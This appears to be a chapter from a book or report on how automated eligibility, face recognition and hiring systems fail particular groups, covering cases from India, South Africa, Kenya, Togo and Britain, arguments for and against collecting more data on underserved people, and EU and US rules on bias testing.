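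According to The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), the system had verified the identity and matched the face of 97.87 percent of 43.7 million eligible recipients by June 2026, leaving 932,322 people unmatched. The unmatched share was 0.06 percent in Karnataka, 9 percent in Kerala and 25 percent in Arunachal Pradesh. Faces are unlikely to differ that much between states, so enrollment, paperwork or internet access probably explains most of the variation.

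Some of the unmatched people may have received their food anyway. Two members of parliament asked how many recipients had gone without because of failed checks, but the ministry gave the matching rate instead. It also pointed to safeguards that let workers match faces offline and let a woman who can't travel to the center nominate someone to collect her food. The second safeguard addresses difficulty traveling rather than the software's failure to recognize a face.

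A high matching rate also doesn't mean people are getting food. Deccan Herald reported that about 91 percent of the children in the program had completed their paperwork by December 2025, but only about 53 percent had received rations. The report's totals are inconsistent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Other children never reach the face check. Decode's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old in Jharkhand who goes to the government preschool every morning but has no record in the program's app. She was born in a private hospital, and her family had trouble getting her birth certificate recognized.

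The ministry has not published enough to judge whether the checks are worth these losses. BOOM reported that the ministry had not disclosed whether anyone tested the software's accuracy on pregnant women, or how many fraudulent claims the system had prevented. Those figures are needed to fill in a table like the one above.

### How South Africa decided who was poor

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays working-age adults with little or no income 370 rand a month, or about $23. The government created it in May 2020, during the pandemic. Under regulations introduced in 2022 and later amended, the process worked like this:

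1. The applicant applied online, with no option to apply at an office.
2. Software searched government databases for the applicant, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records.
3. It checked with the applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month. Anything above 624 rand led to a refusal.
4. If the databases and the bank disagreed, the bank's answer prevailed.
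5. The applicant could appeal online within 90 days but could not submit new evidence.

A woman with no income would therefore fail the income check if a neighbor without a bank account used hers to receive 700 rand. The bank's figure would be correct, but a deposit is a poor proxy for income, just as spending was a poor proxy for illness in the hospital software described earlier.

Two campaign groups challenged the rules, and the High Court in Pretoria found several of them unconstitutional in January 2025. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) held that income means money received regularly from work or investments, not every deposit. Judge Twala found that the databases were out of date and that it was absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's records. He rejected the online-only rule because many people poor enough to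 qualify have no smartphone or internet access.

Twala also concluded that the government had used these barriers to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for only 10.5 million. Exclusion errors help an agency in that position stay within its budget, so it has little reason to fix them.

The government argued that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, that no other method verifies income as reliably as a bank check, and that a broader appeal process could correct mistakes. It also said the campaigners' definition of income could raise the cost by as much as 60 billion rand a year. A tight budget may justify a smaller grant or a lower income limit, which voters can see and debate. It is a weaker defense of inaccurate vetting, which directs money to the people with the tidiest records instead of the poorest.

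Estimates of how many people the system wrongly refuses are rough. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that the system falsely rejected 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs, without rechecking individual cases. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners now cite a database error rate of 33 percent and say that 99 percent of appeals fail. Because the appeal panel cannot see new evidence under these rules, a failure rate that high mostly shows that the panel had no basis for disagreeing with the software, and is weak evidence that the refusals were correct.

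Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at 69 percent. The immediate drop came from fewer people applying, not from software refusing a larger share of them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. The online-only rule may have kept people away, but the government cut the income limit to 350 rand at the same time. A legal settlement later raised it to 624 rand.

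The government appealed the High Court's order. At the hearing in August 2026, it warned that the order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other assistance did enough for people without phones or digital skills. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on November 25 that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet ruled and that about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

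### Predicting income in Kenya

South Africa's vetting applied fixed rules to bank and government records, whereas Kenya's Social Health Authority uses a model trained on data. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model predicts a household's income from 43 variables, such as the gender of the household head and whether the roof is tile or iron sheet. The prediction helps set the household's health insurance premium. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues write that the poorest were meant to pay as little as possible, instead of the old system's flat rate.

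An audit by Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, found that the model appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and underestimate the incomes of wealthier ones. iAfrica reports that the model predicted twice the actual income for two farmers the journalists tested.

A model with weak evidence tends to produce this pattern because its predictions stay close to the average, as a lender's estimates do for people with little credit history. Suppose the average income is 30,000 shillings a month and the variables explain half of the variation in income. In a simple linear model, the average prediction would be 21,000 for households that earn 12,000 and 45,000 for those that earn 60,000. The model can be right on average and still overcharge the poor and undercharge the rich. Training it on more households would not change this without variables that reveal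 more about income.

According to Africa Uncensored, consultants had warned the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", and advised it to focus on managing risks in the short term rather than on improving accuracy. But the authority says the tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*).

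The audit does not show whether the model is worse than the flat rate it replaced, because a flat rate also takes a larger share of a poor household's income. Finding out would require comparing what the same households paid under each system and how many went without cover.

### Finding poor people through their phones in Togo

A similar kind of prediction had better results in Togo, where the alternatives were worse. When the pandemic began, the government had no comprehensive register of poor households. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on survey answers and phone records to recognize how poor people use their phones. The model ranked mobile subscribers by predicted poverty, and an emergency program sent cash to those ranked poorest.

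The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the government's other main option, choosing recipients by where they lived, but it still left out many of the people the program was meant to reach. For example, if choosing by area had missed 60 of every 100 of those people, the phone model would have missed between 47 and 58.

Aiken and colleagues also compared the model with methods that use a complete register of households, which Togo did not have. The model made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than those methods. Phone data are therefore most useful in an emergency, when a government cannot wait for a survey. Even then, the data leave out people without a phone, some of whom are among the poorest.

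The consequences of an error also differed. A poor person whom Togo's model missed did not get a new payment, while one whom Kenya's model assessed wrongly was billed more for health cover. According to Twala, South Africa's digital grant scheme benefited more than 16 million people in its early stages, before the government tightened the rules.

### Barred from a shop

Face recognition can also shut people out of private businesses. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, published in October 2026, describes a man at Home Bargains, a British discount chain. Staff wrongly accused him of shoplifting and ordered him to leave, and he was afraid to go into a shop afterwards. At a Budgens supermarket, staff accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before and told her to leave, although she had not been there for months.

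TechRadar reports that it is often unclear who is to blame in such cases. At least three different errors look the same to the customer:

- The software matches the customer to somebody else on the shop's watchlist. Raising the match threshold would make this less common.
- Staff have put an innocent customer on the watchlist. The software then recognizes that person correctly, and a more accurate program would only find them more reliably. The shop needs to require better evidence before it adds anyone.
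- The software gives a correct alert, but staff approach the wrong customer. The shop needs a better procedure for checking alerts.

A manager could usually tell these errors apart by comparing the customer with the watchlist photograph and the camera image that set off the alert. Doing this before speaking to the customer would prevent the first and third. The second is the most damaging if several chains share a watchlist, because one false accusation then affects the person in every chain's shops.

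### When everyone uses the same system

One wrong refusal does less harm if the person can try elsewhere. Suppose three employers each wrongly refuse 10 percent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse a particular suitable applicant is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. If all three use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10 percent.

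| Wrong refusals per applicant | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 10% |

The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both columns. With a shared model, fewer people are wrongly refused, but those who are get rejected by all three employers. Even a more accurate shared model that wrongly refused only 2 percent of applicants would leave 20 times as many people with no employer willing to accept them as the three independent employers would.

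The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer who rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason may do little wrong, since the applicant can still try other employers. But when the same arbitrary reason is applied across much of the job market, it closes off opportunities without justification. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarizes their view, such exclusion is unfair even if the system's overall accuracy is high. The argument does not apply to rejections made for good reasons, such as every airline refusing to hire a pilot who cannot fly.

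*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed a way to measure the effect, which divides the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected by chance:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{every system fails the person})}{\prod_i P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

In the example, $H$ is 1 for independent employers and 0.1/0.001, or 100, for the shared model.

Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to commercial systems for images, speech and text. They found that more people received wrong results from every available system than would be expected by chance. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already served correctly. Some of the shared failures could occur without shared technology, because some inputs, such as blurred photographs, are hard for every system.

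The largest test so far comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random players. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected those without further consideration.

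Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10 percent for all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4 percent for all ten. If it had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants for each position, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with chance more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found significantly more people rejected for every position they applied to than chance predicts.

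Applicants faced repeated rejection partly because the company stored their game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against their later applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

But weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judged them separately. To address this, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied at the rate expected by chance. The economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, though, so employers had few real differences in quality to agree about. The pymetrics applicants were real people who may have differed a lot, which makes the comparison less convincing.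 The study shows that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how much of this happened because employers shared a vendor.

The results of a simulation were less bleak. The researchers had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants would have had to find those jobs. To bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had tried, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

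The effects also differed by race. US regulators look more closely at a job if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But 10.6 percent of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

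Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up the pattern of errors, for example by having employers use different models or add randomness. Letting applicants replay the games sooner would be a simpler first step in the pymetrics case. An advantage of sharing a vendor is that one successful correction can fix a person's record with every employer at once.

### Appeals and human fallback

An appeal can correct a system's mistake only if the person hearing it has evidence that the system lacked. South Africa barred new evidence on appeal, and the government conceded in court that the process was too narrow. A claimant should be able to show that a deposit belonged to a neighbor, and an official should have the authority to accept that explanation over the bank's figure. People whose faces or fingerprints repeatedly fail to scan need a way to collect their food without another scan.

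Letting staff make the final decision helps less if software chooses whom they investigate. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's welfare department is testing a model that selects benefit claims for review, while staff make all the decisions. The model should therefore be unable to stop a payment by itself. But if it selects one group more often, people in that group will have to produce documents more often, and some will lose money because they miss a deadline.

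Even a fair appeal can come too late for someone who needs food this week, so an agency could keep paying people until it has reviewed their appeals. Under the strict check in the invented scheme, the agency refuses 45 entitled people and 80 ineligible ones. If all of them appealed and each review took a month, continuing to pay South Africa's 370 rand a month would give ineligible people 29,600 rand and spare 45 entitled people a month without support. The cost would fall if fewer ineligible people appealed or the agency reviewed cases faster.

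## Whether everyone should be modelled

The four-year-old in Jharkhand who has no record in the nutrition program's app might get her food if officials registered her. Cases like hers suggest that governments and developers should gather more data about the people their systems serve badly. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that models people poorly gives them worse service.
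2. Whoever provides a system owes comparable service to everyone it serves or affects.
3. Modeling badly served people better requires more data about them.
4. Providers should therefore gather that data.

### Testing the argument

Poor modelling usually makes service worse. But the argument for modelling everyone also depends on better modelling making service better, and whether it does depends on what the system is for. The more accurately Meta's system predicts who will click on a scam ad, the more scam ads it shows those people. Extra information about a user can also make answers less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more questions about other people's emotions wrong when it had a profile of its user.

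Some providers owe people more service than others do. A welfare office owes its claimants a great deal because they have a legal right to the benefit and can't get it elsewhere. A carmaker has a strong duty to pedestrians because it puts them at risk without asking. A company with a film recommendation app owes less to people who can easily use another one. Providers can also treat people equally without modelling them at all. A shop could take down its face recognition cameras, and a government could pay a grant to everyone instead of predicting who is poor.

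More data is only sometimes the remedy. It greatly reduced one speech model's errors in Nigerian languages, but the American hospital software needed a different prediction target.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because data can also harm the people it describes. It follows only if the benefit to these people outweighs the harm and nothing less intrusive would work as well. The main objections to universal inclusion are cases where at least one of these conditions fails.

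### Better recognition, more policing

In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein objected to making face recognition work better on Black faces, because police would use the improved software against Black people. *Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) quotes his statement that "the struggle for liberation is not a struggle for diversity and inclusion".

Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people from one group, 100 of whom are on a watchlist. The software recognizes 60 percent of the listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 500 of the others. After training on more faces from the group, it recognizes 95 percent and wrongly flags 1 in 5,000.

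| Software | Listed people stopped | Others stopped by mistake | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Improved | 95 | 2 | 97 |

The improvement benefits the group by sparing 18 people a mistaken stop. Whether the 35 extra correct stops also benefit the group depends on who is on the list. If the list contains people wanted for violent crimes, most of the group probably gains, but if it contains people who attended a protest, the better software does more harm than the old software did.

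Leaving the software inaccurate is a poor defense, though, because police may use it anyway. British forces went back to a threshold they knew produced far more false positives for Black and Asian people. Hassein's objection is therefore a better argument for restricting police use of face recognition than for keeping Black faces out of the training data.

Records can also last longer than the purpose officials made them for. Hoffmann recounts that special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples helped the US government force them off their land, and that officials later used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. More complete records would have made both easier. A person deciding whether to be counted has to consider how future governments might use the records, as well as the present one.

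### Categories with no right answer

Collecting more data cannot make a system represent a person correctly if it has no correct category for them. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined research on automatic gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, Keyes reviewed 58 papers from 30 years of research. Researchers treated gender as binary more than 90 percent of the time and as unchangeable more than 70 percent of the time. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physical more than 80 percent of the time.

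A classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" has zero accuracy for non-binary people, and training it on more photographs of them would not change that. A third category would make a correct answer possible, but the software would still have to guess gender from a face, which may not show it. The same problem affects a transgender woman whom the software classifies as a man. Scheuerman (2019) cites interviews in which Hamidi and colleagues found widespread concern about the technology among transgender and non-binary people.

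Keyes recommends alternatives to automatic gender recognition, and these can be simple. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used the technology to give women a discount for International Women's Day. The transport company could instead have let passengers declare that they were women. Some men would have lied to get a cheaper ticket, but the company would have lost little, and the machines would not have misclassified any women as men.

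Researchers can't always ask people their gender. For example, a researcher checking whether the old photographs in a textbook mostly show men can't ask the people in them. But she needs only a rough total, so she can report how many people *appear* to be men without assigning a gender to any individual.

### Inclusion on bad terms

Social scientists use the term "predatory inclusion" for giving an excluded group access to something on terms that undo much of the benefit. The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor describes how American lenders, after decades of refusing mortgages to Black buyers, began offering them federally insured loans around 1970, often for dilapidated houses. The insurance covered the lenders' losses, so they could profit even if a family lost its home.

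Better data could produce a modern version. Suppose a woman with a thin credit file wants to borrow $1,000 for a year, and new data show that she has a 95 percent chance of repaying. Ignoring other costs, a lender would break even at about $53 in interest, since 0.95 × $1,053 is roughly $1,000. But if the data also show that no one else will lend to her, the lender could charge $400. Predicting repayment helps her get a loan, but the lender can overcharge her if it can also predict how desperate she is. A rule on what lenders may predict, or a cap on interest, would protect her better than a general decision for or against collecting data.

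Collecting the data can also exploit people. Hoffmann mentions a case in which low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and college students to make a face recognition dataset more diverse. The people photographed had no chance to refuse or to ask for a share of the value, though the resulting software might work better for people who look like them.

### Hoffmann's critique

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies the ethics of information technology at the University of Washington, objects to inclusion as a goal, as well as to bad ways of pursuing it. She argues that companies admit their systems harm people and then offer a more inclusive version as the solution. This leaves the same companies in charge and shifts the question from whether anyone should build the system to how to build it better. The companies also gain favorable publicity and more detailed data, and may persuade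 regulators to leave them alone.

One of Hoffmann's examples is the dating app Tinder. After reports that other users were harassing transgender people, Tinder offered more gender options and advertised the change. Hoffmann accepts that such options can reduce harm to individuals, but objects that they make transgender users responsible for managing their own safety while the company avoids answering for the harassment. Another example is IBM, which responded to *Gender Shades* by releasing a very large set of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age.

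Hoffmann describes her selection of documents as open-ended and provocative rather than complete, so it can't show how often talk of inclusion delays regulation or replaces a larger reform. Companies also sometimes stop developing or selling a technology. She writes in a note that, while she was revising the article, IBM announced plans to end its work on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police.

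Her critique is most persuasive about systems that people have good reason to reject altogether. It is less persuasive when a hospital corrects its software so that sicker patients get a nurse. Those patients want that care, and refusing to improve the software would leave them without it while someone worked on the larger injustice.

### Visibility as a right and a risk

Linnet Taylor, a Dutch-based scholar of data ethics, gives both claims a place in *What is data justice* (2017). She defines data justice as Taylor's abstract puts it: "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through the data they produce. Her account has three pillars, each of which combines a claim to something with a freedom from something:

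- *Visibility*: people need access to representation, and they also need privacy.
- *Engagement with technology*: people should share in the benefits of data, and should also be free to choose which technologies they use.
- *Antidiscrimination*: people should be able to challenge biased treatment, and governments should prevent it.

Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019) quotes Taylor as including "the need to opt out of data collection or processing" in data justice. Taylor therefore rejects the assumption that being visible through data is a condition of living in a modern society. On her view, Lerman's worker in Camden could claim a fair share of public services without having to carry a smartphone to be counted.

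Taylor's pillars don't settle what should happen when being represented conflicts with staying out of the data, as when a clinic can't test its software on a group whose members want no record of their ethnicity. But justice includes both, so a government can fail Taylor's test either by leaving people unregistered or by registering them by force.

### When a community controls the data

Someone also has to decide the terms on which a group becomes visible. *Advancing data justice research and practice* (2025) notes that European and American academics mostly set the terms of early work on data justice, including which problems counted and what the answers might be. Indigenous groups have developed another approach, data sovereignty, in which a people has authority over data about its members, land and culture.

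Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, applied this idea to speech recognition. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It declined to give them to large technology companies, and it wrote a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that requires any use of the data to benefit Māori.

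This case shows that whether to collect more data and who should collect it are separate choices, though the original argument treats them as one. Te Hiku accepted that the language needed more data but rejected the conclusion that any provider should gather it. Speakers of the language got software that recognises their speech, and the community kept control over who else could use their voice recordings.

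Community control has drawbacks and limits. Some Māori speakers may prefer a global company's voice assistant to a local tool, and the broadcaster's decision also affects them. A small organization may not be able to keep up with companies that have far more computing power. A license can't protect recordings that are already public. OpenAI's speech model Whisper learned some Māori from audio on the web, and members of Te Hiku's team objected that nobody had asked the community.

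### What refusal costs

People usually can't avoid being affected by a system, even if they refuse to use it. A wheelchair user who keeps her picture out of every dataset still has to cross the road in front of cars whose detectors may not have been trained on images of wheelchairs. More data is the safer choice for her. The detector has to recognize a person in a wheelchair, but it doesn't have to identify her. Volunteers can supply the pictures, and developers can blur their faces if tests show that the detector still works.

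Refusal also harms people when an essential service depends on the system. In Jharkhand, households without a linked Aadhaar number lost some of their food. Few people would call that a free choice, and a right to refuse means little unless people who refuse can still get essential services.

One person's refusal can also make the system worse for others in the group. Suppose part of the group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from its members. If 60 percent of them withdraw their data, that part of the error rises by about 58 percent for everyone in the group, including those who stayed, since $1/\sqrt{0.4}\approx 1.58$. Consent can have the opposite effect, because a model trained on volunteers' voices can recognize the accents of people who never volunteered. These effects are a reason for groups to make some decisions together, even though doing so will override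 some members.

### Partial answers

Consent works best when people can say no without losing anything. A company meets this condition if it pays volunteers for voice recordings and tells them what it will do with the results, but a ration shop doesn't if it turns away anyone who won't give a fingerprint. Consent should also cover a stated purpose and end on a stated date, because people in a census can't agree in advance to every later use of their data.

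*Community control* suits shared things such as a language but works less well for scattered groups. People with a rare facial injury, for example, may have no organization that could speak for them.

*Local testing* can reveal a problem without a central collection of records. Suppose three hospitals test the same diagnostic model on their own minority patients. They have 40, 25 and 35 such patients, and the model makes 6, 5 and 4 mistakes. Each hospital sends the developer only those two numbers. The combined error rate is

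$$\frac{6+5+4}{40+25+35}=15\text{ percent}$$

with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the rate for other patients is 5 percent, the developer has good evidence of a gap and has not seen a single medical record. Each hospital still has to know which patients belong to the minority, and a hospital with only one such patient would reveal whether the model had misdiagnosed that person. Testing also takes far less data than repair. A hundred patients may be enough to find the gap, but closing it could take thousands more if a shortage of examples is the cause.

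*A non-automated route* helps people whom the system fails and people who don't want it to model them. It need not be expensive. If 2 percent of a million claimants choose to see an official once a year for half an hour each, the agency needs 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time employees. The route has to be nearly as quick as the automated one, or it penalises people for refusing to be modelled. It also doesn't help the pedestrian, who never applied for anything.

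Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect and dropped the duty of developers and users of AI to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists human review among the requirements of the new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Review can help individuals who ask for it, but a reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss a pattern of errors against a group.

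### What European law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 10, the data that developers use to train and test these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The current version of the text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used. This protects people who are not the system's users, such as loan applicants. Developers must look for biases and gaps in the data, and take appropriate measures against the biases they find.

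The article sets no numerical threshold, so a developer might claim that matching each group's share of the population is enough. The reference to the intended purpose seems to favor a stricter reading, in which the developer needs enough records from each group for the model to work for that group. Technical standards could settle this, but they are late, and lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

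The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made those amendments in July. It set the following dates for the duties on high-risk systems, including Article 10:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

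Other systems put on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a model from 2027 for years without meeting Article 10.

Testing for bias often requires information that European law otherwise protects, such as a person's ethnicity, religion or health. The amended Act moves the rules on using such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026. A developer of a high-risk system may use the data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

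Article 4a also extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, but it does not oblige this wider group to test for bias. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be "necessary". Lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection bodies had recommended that test in January.

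These conditions address some of the objections to inclusion. If officials had deleted census records once the records had served their purpose, later officials could not have used them to find people. The ban on sharing also favors local testing, since hospitals can send a developer error counts instead of patients' ethnicities. But Article 10 can't address Hassein's objection. It can require police face recognition to work well on more people, but other parts of the law govern whether police should have it.

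### A contrasting American rule

American lending law has long restricted the data that a lender would need for such tests. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from the FDIC, a bank regulator, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include lenders that test themselves and cases in which another law requires the information.

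Until this year, the rules also recognized disparate impact, in which a policy that treats everyone alike harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, removed this "effects test" in April 2026 and declared that the lending law does not recognize such claims (*12 CFR Part 1002*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

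Suppose a lender's model approves good borrowers from a minority far less often because their credit files are thin. Under the old rule, those borrowers could argue that the lender should have used a fairer method that served its business equally well. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, and there is seldom such evidence in a model that never received anyone's race. The new rule also gives the lender less reason to look for the gap in approval rates.

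Supporters of the change can say that liability for unequal results pushes lenders to consider race, which the law was meant to stop. Opponents reply that an applicant loses the same loan whatever the lender intended. The courts have not yet decided whether the agency could make the change. Written arguments in one lawsuit are scheduled to run into December, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed another lawsuit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organization representing them.

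### Whom the rules leave out

Article 10 does not protect most users of ordinary chatbots, because general conversation is not a high-risk use. A company may sell a chatbot in Europe that answers poorly in Central Kanuri or gives worse science answers to people who write like Alexei. Article 4a would let the company use sensitive data to investigate such problems but would not require it to do so.

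Pedestrians are also largely outside the article. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that only a few provisions apply to products under certain separate safety laws, including cars. Any duty to test cars' pedestrian detectors on children and wheelchair users therefore has to come mainly from vehicle regulation. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where misidentifying someone can be fatal.

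The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU and those whose output is used there, so a European company that built an insurance model for use only in Kenya would have no duty to Kenyan households under Article 10.

Neither the European nor the American rules give a language community authority over its recordings. European data protection law gives rights to identifiable individuals, so a speaker might be able to have her voice removed from a dataset. Te Hiku's claim concerns the language, which belongs to no single speaker, so the broadcaster has to rely on its license and on companies' willingness to respect it.
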